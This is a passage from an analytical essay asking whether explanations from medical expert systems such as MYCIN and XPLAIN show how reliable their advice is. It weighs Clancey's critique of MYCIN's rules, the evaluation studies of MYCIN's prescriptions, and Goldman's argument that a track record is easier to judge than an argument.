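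| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Explaining decisions ranked first among the 15 items. The physicians also agreed more about explaining decisions (standard deviation 0.80) than about never making an incorrect diagnosis (1.31). Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, "even if it has impressive diagnostic accuracy".

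The two low-scoring statements in the table were about infallibility, so the table doesn't show that physicians cared more about explanation than about accuracy. A physician can think it unreasonable to demand that a program *never* misdiagnose and still want to know whether it is right 60% or 95% of the time. None of the 15 statements was about whether a program should have a known or tested accuracy. In a separate list of expectations, one statement used the word "unreliable", but it referred to computer malfunctions, and a program can apply a bad rule without malfunctioning. The physicians thought malfunctions fairly unlikely to be a problem (0.51, on a scale where positive numbers meant "unlikely").

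Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion about impressive accuracy goes beyond their data, because the survey didn't make anyone choose between an accurate program that explained nothing and a less accurate one that explained everything. Their statistical analysis suggests that physicians' demands for explanation and for infallibility were largely separate. The statements about infallibility formed their own group, which correlated little with the group that contained explanation.

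Teach and Shortliffe advised designers that physicians would accept a system that performed as well as a human expert if it could also explain itself and interact well. The advice is sensible, but it leaves open how a physician would know that the system performed that well.

The sample was also unusual, since more than half of the respondents had chosen to attend a course on the subject. Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country, although elsewhere they say they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. Even with a perfect sample, the survey would have measured only what physicians demand of a program, not what they can work out from its explanations.

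Shortliffe himself treated reliability and justification as separate questions. His list of seven questions that physicians ask about a consultation system includes both "Is its performance reliable?" and whether the system justifies its advice. He would not have needed both if a good justification were enough to show that the system's performance was reliable.

Clinicians today don't all share the priorities of 1980. In interviews about software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation of electrocardiograms* (2025) found that most clinicians did not particularly need to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One wanted to know less, because there was already too much to deal with. A few thought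 explanations would be valuable, partly because they might reveal an algorithm's weaknesses. The majority's answer depends on a guarantee of accuracy, which a physician with only a rule trace doesn't have.

### The argument in modern medical AI

Most recent defenders of explanation write about machine learning, where the system learns patterns from data and may have no readable rules. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications arguing for or against requiring explanations in clinical AI and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

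*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) gives one of the fullest statements of the case. It distinguishes two levels of explanation. A first-level explanation shows how a system reaches conclusions in general, for example by ranking the kinds of information it relies on most. A second-level explanation shows which features mattered for one patient. MYCIN offered something like both, since a physician could ask general questions about its knowledge base or ask HOW it had reached a conclusion in the current case.

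Their main medical argument is that an explanation, unlike a bare recommendation, gives clinicians a way to settle disagreements with the system. When a recommendation is far from what a clinician expected, the clinician can check whether the factors behind it make clinical sense. This may show that the system used a factor badly or that the clinician overlooked something.

Amann and colleagues also give an example in which an explanation would have been a better guide than a test result. Researchers at Mount Sinai hospital trained a model to identify high-risk patients from X-rays. It performed very well there but much worse elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for Mount Sinai's intensive-care patients rather than the illness. An explanation that showed what the model relied on could have exposed the problem before the model was used elsewhere, even though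 its accuracy at Mount Sinai was high. A rule-based system with the same flaw would have a rule with the condition "if the X-ray came from machine B", which a physician would spot at once.

This is the best evidence for carry-over, because a physician would learn something about every future case from one look at the reasoning. But the physician would learn only that the system is unreliable. A model whose explanations look medically sensible could still be wrong a third of the time.

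Amann and colleagues acknowledge that explanations help mostly with systematic errors, which affect particular groups of patients. They write that random errors, which arise from things like noise and recording mistakes in medical data, are much harder to identify and "will likely go unnoticed" when the clinician and the system agree.

Rule-based systems can make both kinds of error. If the Alberta rule against repeat hepatitis B tests lacked its exception for sexual assault, a clinician treating a patient who had been assaulted could read the reason on the screen, see that it didn't justify withholding the test, and order it anyway. The failures of the one-rule gentamicin program are more like random errors, because the physician agrees with the rule every time and the rule is medically sound.

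The concession matters a great deal for reliability because a success rate counts both systematic and random errors. A physician who noticed every systematic error but no random ones would overestimate the system's reliability and could not tell by how much.

Clinicians' habits probably make this worse. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, one clinician said they might open the explanation if the system's estimate of a patient's risk differed from their own, but would probably not bother if the two matched. Skipping those explanations is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves the cases of agreement unexamined, and any mistakes the clinician and the system share would be among them. Amann and colleagues themselves note that physicians rarely have time for deep analysis even when they disagree with the system.

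Amann and colleagues assume that a system has already gone through clinical validation, and argue that physicians need explanations as well because even a validated system makes errors. The responsibility argument now makes a similar assumption. *Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability rules, argues that explanations transfer control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the practitioner. Once a system is accurate enough for certification, but not before, explanation therefore matters more to the manufacturer than further accuracy, so a physician who accepts responsibility on these terms is relying on somebody else's measurement of the system.

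*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends explanations that are weaker than MYCIN's. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second program that approximates an opaque system's behaviour, so the explanation may not match the system's real reasoning. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet people still rely on them. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw a map of the image areas that had influenced the AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

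If an approximate explanation can do that, a faithful rule trace might do at least as well, though a highlighted patch on an X-ray is much quicker to check than a chain of rules. The radiologists could look at the patch and see whether there was a lesion, and they improved at judging single images. Hatherley and colleagues do not claim that the maps revealed the AI's success rate, and they recommend giving clinicians information about a system's reliability alongside its explanations.

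Clinicians may need explanations most where they have the fewest other ways to check a system's advice. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (2026) points out that a clinician in a rich country can compare a system's output with further tests or a specialist's opinion, while clinicians in poorer countries often can't. They have to judge the advice from the advice itself, so the paper argues that an understandable explanation is critical there. That seems right, since some means of checking is better than none. But where confirmatory tests are scarce, clinicians also seldom find out afterwards whether the advice was right, so a physician who wrongly trusts an explanation that looks sound may never learn of the mistake.

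## The objection that a rule is shown without the reasons for it

The case for judging a system by its explanations depends on physicians knowing enough medicine to judge the rules they see. William Clancey discovered how much knowledge this requires when he tried to use MYCIN for teaching. He had built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, because he believed that rules taken from experts would make sense to learners. But MYCIN's explanations helped students surprisingly little, and in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) traced the problem to information missing from the rules.

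### The tetracycline rule

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), William Clancey recalled a rule that had puzzled him since 1975, soon after he joined the MYCIN project: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline (an antibiotic). He knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct.

MYCIN has a rule against giving tetracycline to children. The drug settles in growing bones through a process called chelation, and this discolours the child's permanent teeth. Physicians try to avoid drugs that cause undesirable changes to the body such as this. MYCIN can print the rule but not this reasoning, because nobody stored it. The program could choose a drug without it, since the reasoning is the same for every child.

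The missing steps matter when the patient is unusual. Suppose a 6-year-old has an infection that could be fatal without tetracycline. A physician who knows that the harm is stained teeth will break the rule and prescribe the drug, but one who knows only the rule might think tetracycline is deadly to small children and withhold it. Clancey (1982) had already noted in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of the paper, that experts can break a rule in difficult cases because they can reason about its justification.

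Another of his examples is a fungal meningitis, caused by *Coccidioides*, that people normally catch in California's San Joaquin Valley. One year it appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because freak winds had carried the organism there. A rule based on travel to the valley would miss these patients, but a physician who knew that travel matters because it exposes people to the organism could work out what had happened.

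In both examples, the rule could still be right for nearly everyone. Knowing the reason for the rule helps a physician recognise the rare patient for whom it is incorrect, but the physician cannot work out from that reason how rare such patients are.

### What Rule 543 leaves out

Clancey worked out the missing knowledge in most detail for a rule about steroids. In his sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician types WHY three times and sees three rules. The first is that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The second is that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. The third, Rule 543, is that if the infection is bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids,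 then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The physician can now see how the question relates to the organism, but nothing on the screen connects steroids with these three bacteria. Clancey calls the missing medical reason *support*. Here, the reason is that steroids weaken the immune response, so Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that normally live in the body, can cause an infection.

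A second layer, *structure*, is the set of categories that organise the medical facts. Steroids are one of several things that make a patient a compromised host, and physicians look for unusual causes of meningitis in compromised hosts. The three bacteria in the rule are gram-negative rods, which are among those unusual causes. MYCIN stores none of these relationships, nor the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

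The *strategy* is the plan that uses these categories. Here the plan is to look for anything about the patient that widens the range of possible causes. Because the strategy doesn't mention meningitis or steroids, a physician could follow it with other diseases.

Support gives a physician a reason to believe Rule 543. Structure could show what the rule omits. Rule 543 doesn't mention *Listeria*, for example, but Clancey's later system, NEOMYCIN, includes it among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. A physician who saw that category beside the rule might ask whether MYCIN had considered *Listeria*. Strategy mostly helps the physician understand MYCIN's questions.

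### Four kinds of reason

Not every rule needs a story about disease. Clancey sorted the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds:

- Identification: the rule classifies something by its properties. Rule 36, which takes a gram-negative anaerobic rod to be bacteroides, is of this kind.
- Cause: the condition and the conclusion belong to one causal process, as in the rules about tetracycline and steroids.
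- World fact: the rule relies on common knowledge, such as that a male patient is not pregnant.
- Domain fact: the rule follows from a medical definition. A drug that the patient swallowed and absorbed poorly was not given "adequately", because an adequate dose has to reach a high enough level in the body.

Telling the physician which kind of reason applies is usually enough for rules justified by identification, world facts or domain facts. Causal rules take more explaining, and for many of them a full explanation didn't exist. Most of MYCIN's causal rules describe complications, where physicians know that one condition leads to another but don't understand when.

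A single rule can also mix medical and non-medical reasons. Rule 535 gives evidence for two bacteria as the cause of meningitis if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. MYCIN prints both conditions the same way, but only alcoholism is medically connected to the infection. The rule's author assumed that children aren't alcoholics and added the age condition so that the program wouldn't ask about a child's drinking. The rule would therefore fail for a 16-year-old alcoholic, and a physician who took the age limit for a medical finding would see nothing wrong.

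### Questions in an arbitrary order

Some of what MYCIN did had no medical reason. When several rules applied to the same goal, it tried them in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. Rule 535 comes before Rule 543, so MYCIN asked about alcohol before steroids. The order would have been reversed if someone had entered the steroids rule first, but a physician might assume it meant that alcohol was the more important possibility.

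The order of conditions *within* a rule is different, because the rule's author chose it. Rule 543 first establishes that the infection is meningitis and only then that it is bacterial, as a physician would narrow down a diagnosis. MYCIN could not explain this choice either. Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt the knowledge base as NEOMYCIN partly to solve this problem. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels) describes how NEOMYCIN represents strategy explicitly and separately from medical knowledge, so it can explain its approach. The rebuilding took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote the rules to find out what they had meant.

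This was a serious defect for teaching, since students would learn a sequence of questions that no physician had planned. It matters less to a physician judging MYCIN's advice, because the program tried all the relevant rules before reaching a conclusion, and its formula for combining supporting evidence gives the same total whatever the order of the evidence.

### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons from which a program was written

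The digitalis program that William Swartout set out to improve also omitted the reasons for its steps. If a user asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, it replied that its goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was accurate but gave no medical reason for the check. Swartout compared the program to a cook who bakes a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmers knew the reasons when they wrote the code, but the code didn't have to include them to work.

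Swartout's (1983) solution, in *XPLAIN*, was to have another program write the advice program and record how it did so. This automatic programmer has two stores of knowledge. One is a model of causes and effects. High calcium, low potassium and a high level of digitalis can each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The other store holds general principles of treatment, for example that a physician should give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to one of its dangers.

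XPLAIN then works from the general to the particular:

1. It starts with the goal of administering digitalis and divides it into smaller goals, such as anticipating poisoning.
2. For that goal, it finds the principle about conditions that add to a drug's dangers.
3. It searches the causal model for conditions that fit, and finds high calcium and low potassium.
4. It inserts each of them into the principle, which gives two instructions: reduce the dose if calcium is high, and reduce it if potassium is low.
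5. It continues until it reaches operations as simple as arithmetic, and saves the whole tree of goals with the principles and causal facts behind it.

When a physician asks why the finished program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN finds that step in the tree and explains that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation, so the program will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that mentions the similarity to potassium.

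The physician can now dispute the medical reasons for the program's steps as well as the steps themselves. XPLAIN builds the program from these reasons, so they match what the program does. Swartout thought such justifications could show that a system rests on sound principles.

Swartout's own revisions show why it helps to state the mechanism. The old program listed thyroid function and advanced age as "sensitivities", alongside calcium and potassium. Swartout came to think this was a mistake, because the first two tend to reduce kidney function, so the body clears digitalis more slowly, but they don't make the patient more sensitive to it. Such a patient may still need less of the drug, but the physician should be considering kidney function.

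XPLAIN prompts the developer for any numerical weight a calculation needs, rather than deriving it. The causal model explains why a patient with high calcium needs less digitalis, but not why the old program multiplied the dose by 0.75 rather than 0.9. The size of the reduction matters because a patient can receive too little digitalis as well as too much.

### Wallis and Shortliffe: fitting the reasons to the reader

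Even a short causal chain can be extended almost indefinitely. Clancey pointed out that a full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds, while most readers are satisfied once they learn about the drug's effect on teeth. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe (1982) tried to find the right stopping point for each reader. They had noticed the same lack of reasons in MYCIN. When asked about treating a *Pseudomonas* infection of the blood, it recommended carbenicillin combined with a second antibiotic but did not indicate that the two drugs are more effective together.

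Their prototype stores medical knowledge as a network of causes and effects. The person who builds the network scores each concept for complexity and for importance, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. An explanation includes both ends of the chain, any concept whose complexity is between the user's level and two points above it, and any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's level. If the user asks for more detail, the upper limit on complexity rises by another two points.

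The table shows what two users would see if they asked how hyperparathyroidism (an overactive parathyroid gland) causes kidney stones.

| Concept, in causal order | Complexity | Importance | Shown at level 3 | Shown at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical signal inside cells) | 9 | 1 | no | no |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | no | yes |
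| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | yes | yes |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | no | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes |

The user at level 3 learns that hyperparathyroidism causes high blood calcium, which causes kidney stones. This explanation is easy to follow, but it sounds more certain than the network justifies. The printed answer omits the certainty factors for two of the links, which are only 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplied as in MYCIN, those two alone would reduce the chain's strength to 0.3.

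The prototype handles uncertainty better when it reasons from an effect back to a cause. One of its rules takes raised bilirubin (a product of broken-down red blood cells) in the fluid around a fetus as a sign that the fetus's blood cells are breaking down. When asked to explain this, the program describes how bilirubin gets into the fluid and warns that the inference is less certain in this direction, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier test of the fluid. A physician who knows the patient recently had such a test has a specific reason to doubt the conclusion. This is probably the most useful kind of justification for judging a single recommendation, although it doesn't include how often each alternative occurs.

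When the builder chose not to break a step into smaller ones, the prototype prints a sentence the builder wrote. Unlike MYCIN's printed rules, such a sentence can become outdated when someone edits the program, as Swartout had pointed out.

Few developers adopted either approach. According to Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, almost all commercial packages for building expert systems used trace-based explanations like MYCIN's, and most explained the rules themselves only with stored text.

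### Which explanations persuaded auditors

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested whether reasons change what users think of a system's advice. They asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered three types of explanation, which correspond roughly to Clancey's distinctions. A trace gave the steps of the reasoning, a justification gave the grounds for those steps, and a strategy explanation gave the overall plan.

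Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. So the reasons Clancey found missing matter to professionals as well as to students, at least in this small group.

However, Ye and Johnson measured whether auditors accepted the advice, not whether they detected errors in it, so an explanation that persuaded an auditor of a wrong conclusion would score as well as one that persuaded an auditor of a correct one. They expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify, which describes much of medicine. But when a decision is hard to verify, it is also hard to tell whether greater acceptance is deserved or is overreliance. To separate the two, researchers have to include advice that they know to be wrong, as van der Waa and colleagues later did.

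### How much the missing reasons matter

A specialist can often supply the missing reasons. An infectious-disease physician who reads Rule 543 probably doesn't need to be told that steroids weaken the immune system. Clancey relied on readers' knowledge when he wrote a small program to explain MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. For the rule about alcoholism, the program explained that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs and are more susceptible to infection. Readers had to fill in that the bacterium normally lives in the throat and travels in the blood from the lungs to the lining of the brain.

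MYCIN's intended users had no such specialist to call, so the objection has more force for them. But even they could recognise a rule as standard practice without knowing why it works. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. MYCIN also performed well without the missing knowledge. A rule that nobody can justify may still be right for most patients, so a gap in the explanation is not evidence that the system is unreliable.

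A convincing justification does not show that a rule is right. Medical students have long learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. According to Clancey, biological research has discredited this explanation, though it remains a useful way to remember the sign. The rule is still sound, but a physician who accepted it because of the explanation would be right by luck, and could just as easily accept a bad rule with an equally convincing explanation.

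People may be especially prone to this mistake. In experiments on everyday arguments, the psychologist Lance Rips found that people tended to overestimate the strength of explanations, which they often confuse with evidence. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians reviewed a display that described an AI model's behaviour as a set of simple rules. They unanimously recommended leaving it out, because it could give users "false security" and teach inexperienced staff rules that nobody had validated. They were partly concerned that the rules only approximated the model. A genuine rule-based system doesn't have that problem, but the worry about unvalidated rules still applies to it.

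Even a true reason usually supports the direction of a rule but not its strength. MYCIN's Rule 500 is a table that converts the protein level in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord into evidence about the type of meningitis. A level below 41, for example, counts 0.7 in favour of a viral infection and 0.5 against a bacterial one. The expert's reason for the table was that infection stimulates the production of protein. That explains the general pattern, but it would fit many other tables equally well, including some that would produce more wrong diagnoses.

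### Clancey's second thoughts

In 1993, a decade after his critique, Clancey still thought that the division into strategy, structure and support held up, but he no longer saw support as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He wrote that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances in which they use it. He now preferred to call a justification a "design rationale", which should record what was wrong with the previous version of the model, judged by how people had used it, so that the next version could be better.

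*Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) describes an earlier project that used justifications to improve a system. The system stores the knowledge from which each rule was derived, along with the assumptions and approximations involved. When a rule fails, the system uses this record to narrow down which underlying beliefs might be at fault. But it needs a known failure to start from, which a physician with only an explanation doesn't have.

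Clancey also described how he would have taught with MYCIN if he had held these views in 1975. He would have shown students some cases that the program handled well, then challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and to explain why it failed. The students would still have needed MYCIN's explanations to work out what had gone wrong, but they would first have needed to know the right answer to each case.

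## The case that only tested performance shows reliability

By 1973, MYCIN's builders had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteremia through the program, changing its rules whenever they found a problem. Two physicians on the project, Cohen and Axline, grew more impressed with the program's advice at each weekly meeting. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the 1984 book, they still pressed for an experiment on randomly selected patients because the whole group thought its own good impressions were too weak as evidence.

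MYCIN's developers knew its rules better than any user would, and they could read every trace of its reasoning. They were best placed to judge its reliability from those traces, but they chose to test its performance instead.

### Two studies at about 75%

Shortliffe ran the first study for his dissertation. Five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford reviewed 15 cases for which MYCIN had recommended treatment. Each specialist ran the first case through the program himself, then read typescripts of the other 14, which showed MYCIN's questions and advice. At several points they had to say whether MYCIN was right about the need for treatment, which organisms mattered, what those organisms were and which drugs to use.

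The specialists approved just under 75% of the advice. The team found this encouraging but low for an expert program. They had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before any clinical use. But nobody knew what a human specialist would have scored.

The specialists complained that they could not get a feel for the patients from a typescript, and wondered how the program could. They also seemed to judge a computer more strictly than they would a colleague. Critics added that specialists from the hospital where the program was built were the wrong people to ask, because prescribing habits and bacterial resistance differ between regions.

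Specialists found that a typescript, which covers what the program asked about the patient, gave them too little information to judge the advice. Explanations in the form of WHY or HOW answers would have added rules, but no new facts about the patient.

The team ran the second study in the mid-1970s, with five evaluators from Stanford and five from other centres, each paid a small fee. This time the evaluators read copies of the patients' charts up to the moment of the treatment decision. They still knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it could not adequately assess how sick the patient was. Some took more than a year to return the forms. The team had refined the bacteremia rules considerably since the first study, yet approval was again about 75%.

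The new rules may have been no better than the old ones, or 75% may have been close to the most that any prescriber could get from experts who disagreed with each other. Neither study could settle this, because the evaluators did not rate a human prescriber in either one.

### The blinded meningitis study

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared MYCIN's prescriptions with those of human prescribers and concealed the source of each. A physician who did not know the program's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten patients from a county hospital's records. The cases were deliberately difficult and varied, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis.

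MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries of ten cases. The team added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions in random order, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator thought it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

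| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
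| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The system's score of 65% was the best in the study, well above the 55.5% average of the five faculty specialists. Without that comparison, it would have looked disappointing after two scores of 75%. The human scores are also some evidence that the ratings measured skill, since the student came last, although one faculty specialist scored below the resident.

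The 75% and 65% figures come from different kinds of study, so the drop does not mean that MYCIN got worse. The earlier studies dealt with bacteremia, and their evaluators knew they were judging a computer. The meningitis study used harder cases and blinded evaluators, and its 65% is a share of individual ratings. *The Problem of Evaluation* overlooks these differences when it compares the 75% directly with what Stanford faculty could achieve. It also puts the faculty's ratings at 70–80% at best, but no faculty specialist in the published table got above 62.5%. The table is the better source because it gives the counts behind the percentages.

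MYCIN's score also depends on the measure used. The same ten prescriptions score 65% by individual ratings, 70% by majority vote and 100% by whether the drugs covered the organism that the laboratory eventually found. In all three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one of them, a meningococcal infection, four evaluators had also chosen penicillin, and the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the organism was known. If one of those four had changed his mind, MYCIN would have scored eight out of ten by majority vote.

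The last column is the easiest to interpret, but prescribers can score well on it by overprescribing. The physicians who treated the patients never missed an organism either. In eight of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

### What ten cases can show

Yu and colleagues named the number of cases as their study's main limitation. The evaluators had to work through ten complex histories and 100 prescriptions, so the team could hardly ask for more. But if a program succeeds in seven of ten randomly chosen cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A perfect score is not much more informative, because a program that misses a treatable organism in one patient out of ten will still complete ten cases without a miss about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). MYCIN beat the best faculty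 specialist by two ratings out of 80.

The cases weren't randomly chosen either. Yu and colleagues wanted a wide range of difficult cases, and feared that ten consecutive admissions would not have tested anybody properly. Their sample makes sense for ranking prescribers, but it is the wrong one for a physician who wants to know how often MYCIN will be right about the patients who come in. The team also ran several hundred other cases through the program and wrote that these confirmed its competence, but gave no figures.

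The evaluators were a further source of doubt. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, compared every pair of evaluators and found that two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. They accepted slightly more than half of all prescriptions, so two people accepting prescriptions at random at that rate would have agreed about 50% of the time. Letsinger looked for a pattern that would explain the disagreement, such as a few odd cases, strict and lenient evaluators, or rival schools of thought, but found only slight clustering. In 15 instances an evaluator rejected a prescription identical to his own, perhaps because he disliked the dose, which he had been told to ignore.

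Letsinger also scored the evaluators' own treatments by having the other evaluators judge them. The evaluators averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than every prescriber in the study, including MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, because they could look at the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

The study supports the conclusion that outside experts liked MYCIN's prescriptions about as much as those of good specialists, and possibly more, on hard cases of meningitis from one county hospital. That finding is valuable, and reading the rules could not have established it. But ten cases are too few to support Yu and colleagues' claim that "the data demonstrate the program's reliability".

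### Why a record is easier to judge than an argument

The philosopher Alvin Goldman offers a general reason for relying on results. In *Experts* (2001), he asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, appraisals of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A physician who has only MYCIN's explanations has only the first of these, arguments.

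Goldman thinks that a layperson learns little directly from experts' arguments. Many of the statements in these arguments are *esoteric*, meaning that the listener can't know whether they are true. The listener also can't tell how strongly they support the conclusion. He may learn something indirectly if one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply, because that suggests the first expert knows the subject better. But in a consultation, no rival expert questions MYCIN, only the physician who came for help.

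A track record avoids the problem because a statement that only specialists can check at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In Goldman's example, someone predicts a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000, only a specialist could tell whether the prediction was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can see whether the eclipse happens. If the same person repeatedly gets such predictions right, a layperson who knows no astronomy can infer that she has expertise. Goldman says the same of a mechanic who names the repair that gets a car running again, and of a doctor who picks a medicine that works from among thousands. He admits that people can seldom look up the records they need.

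MYCIN's results are harder to check than an eclipse prediction because, as *The Problem of Evaluation* points out, patients sometimes die of an infection despite the best treatment and sometimes recover despite the wrong one. The builders therefore counted MYCIN as right if it agreed with the experts, even when both turned out to be wrong. A physician who reads that MYCIN scored 70% is thus trusting the judgment of eight specialists. Only the last column of the table can be checked the way an eclipse prediction can, because the laboratory eventually identifies the organism.

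Unlike Goldman's layperson, a physician has usable opinions of her own about the subject. Goldman treats one expert's assessment of another as a different problem. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, he calls it *direct calibration* when a scientist uses her own opinions on the subject to work out how far to trust a colleague. He also allows for degrees of expertise. An infectious-disease specialist could calibrate MYCIN directly, and a general physician could do so for its more familiar rules.

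But a specialist who compares MYCIN's prescriptions with her own over many patients is compiling a track record, using her choices as the standard. Two meningitis experts agreed on only 59% of prescriptions, so MYCIN's score would depend considerably on which specialist made the comparison.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticises Goldman's approach but shares his starting point. A person faced with conflicting experts can assess either the issue itself or the experts' reliability. The paper calls assessing the issue extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them too great an advantage. A physician reading a rule trace is also trying to assess the issue itself, but has some of the experts' training.

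### Good reasons and bad results in medicine

Physicians know more than laypeople, but they have often had convincing reasons for treatments that failed. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, expecting the supplements to protect them. They stopped the trial early because those participants were developing lung cancer and dying more often than the people who didn't take the supplements. About half of all drugs that reach the final phase of testing fail there, although each had a scientific rationale.

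A treatment can also work when its mechanism is unknown. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century without a settled explanation.

When a whole profession believes a wrong theory, its members are no better than laypeople at spotting the error in a program that repeats it. A 1950s program with the rule "if the patient has breast cancer, recommend radical mastectomy" could have printed the rule and the theory behind it, and most surgeons would have approved of both.

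Explanations can still provide some evidence of reliability. A physician who sees that a program recommends aspirin for pain can draw on existing medical knowledge about aspirin, even if nobody has tested the program. Many rules have similar support, and the physician can use the explanation to identify which ones to look up.

Evidence for individual rules doesn't establish that the whole program is reliable. In *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, a commentary on MYCIN, Wyatt (1999) notes that a rule's contribution to the advice depends critically on which other rules are present. He preferred evidence from trials of whole systems in use. He cites a review of 68 randomised trials of decision support, in which 33 of the 45 systems that advised on treatment or prevention clearly improved clinical practice, compared with only one of five that advised on diagnosis.

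But such trials measure something other than reliability. Wyatt describes a system for managing chest pain in an emergency room that made little difference because most delays came from a shortage of cardiac beds. Patients would still have waited even if the system's advice had always been right.

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that practitioners would, at least at first sight, be obliged to follow AI systems that are more accurate than they are. This worries them because those systems often can't be understood. The problem would have been milder with MYCIN, since a physician who scored lower than the program could at least have asked it to explain its advice.

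### Reliability as a ground for trust

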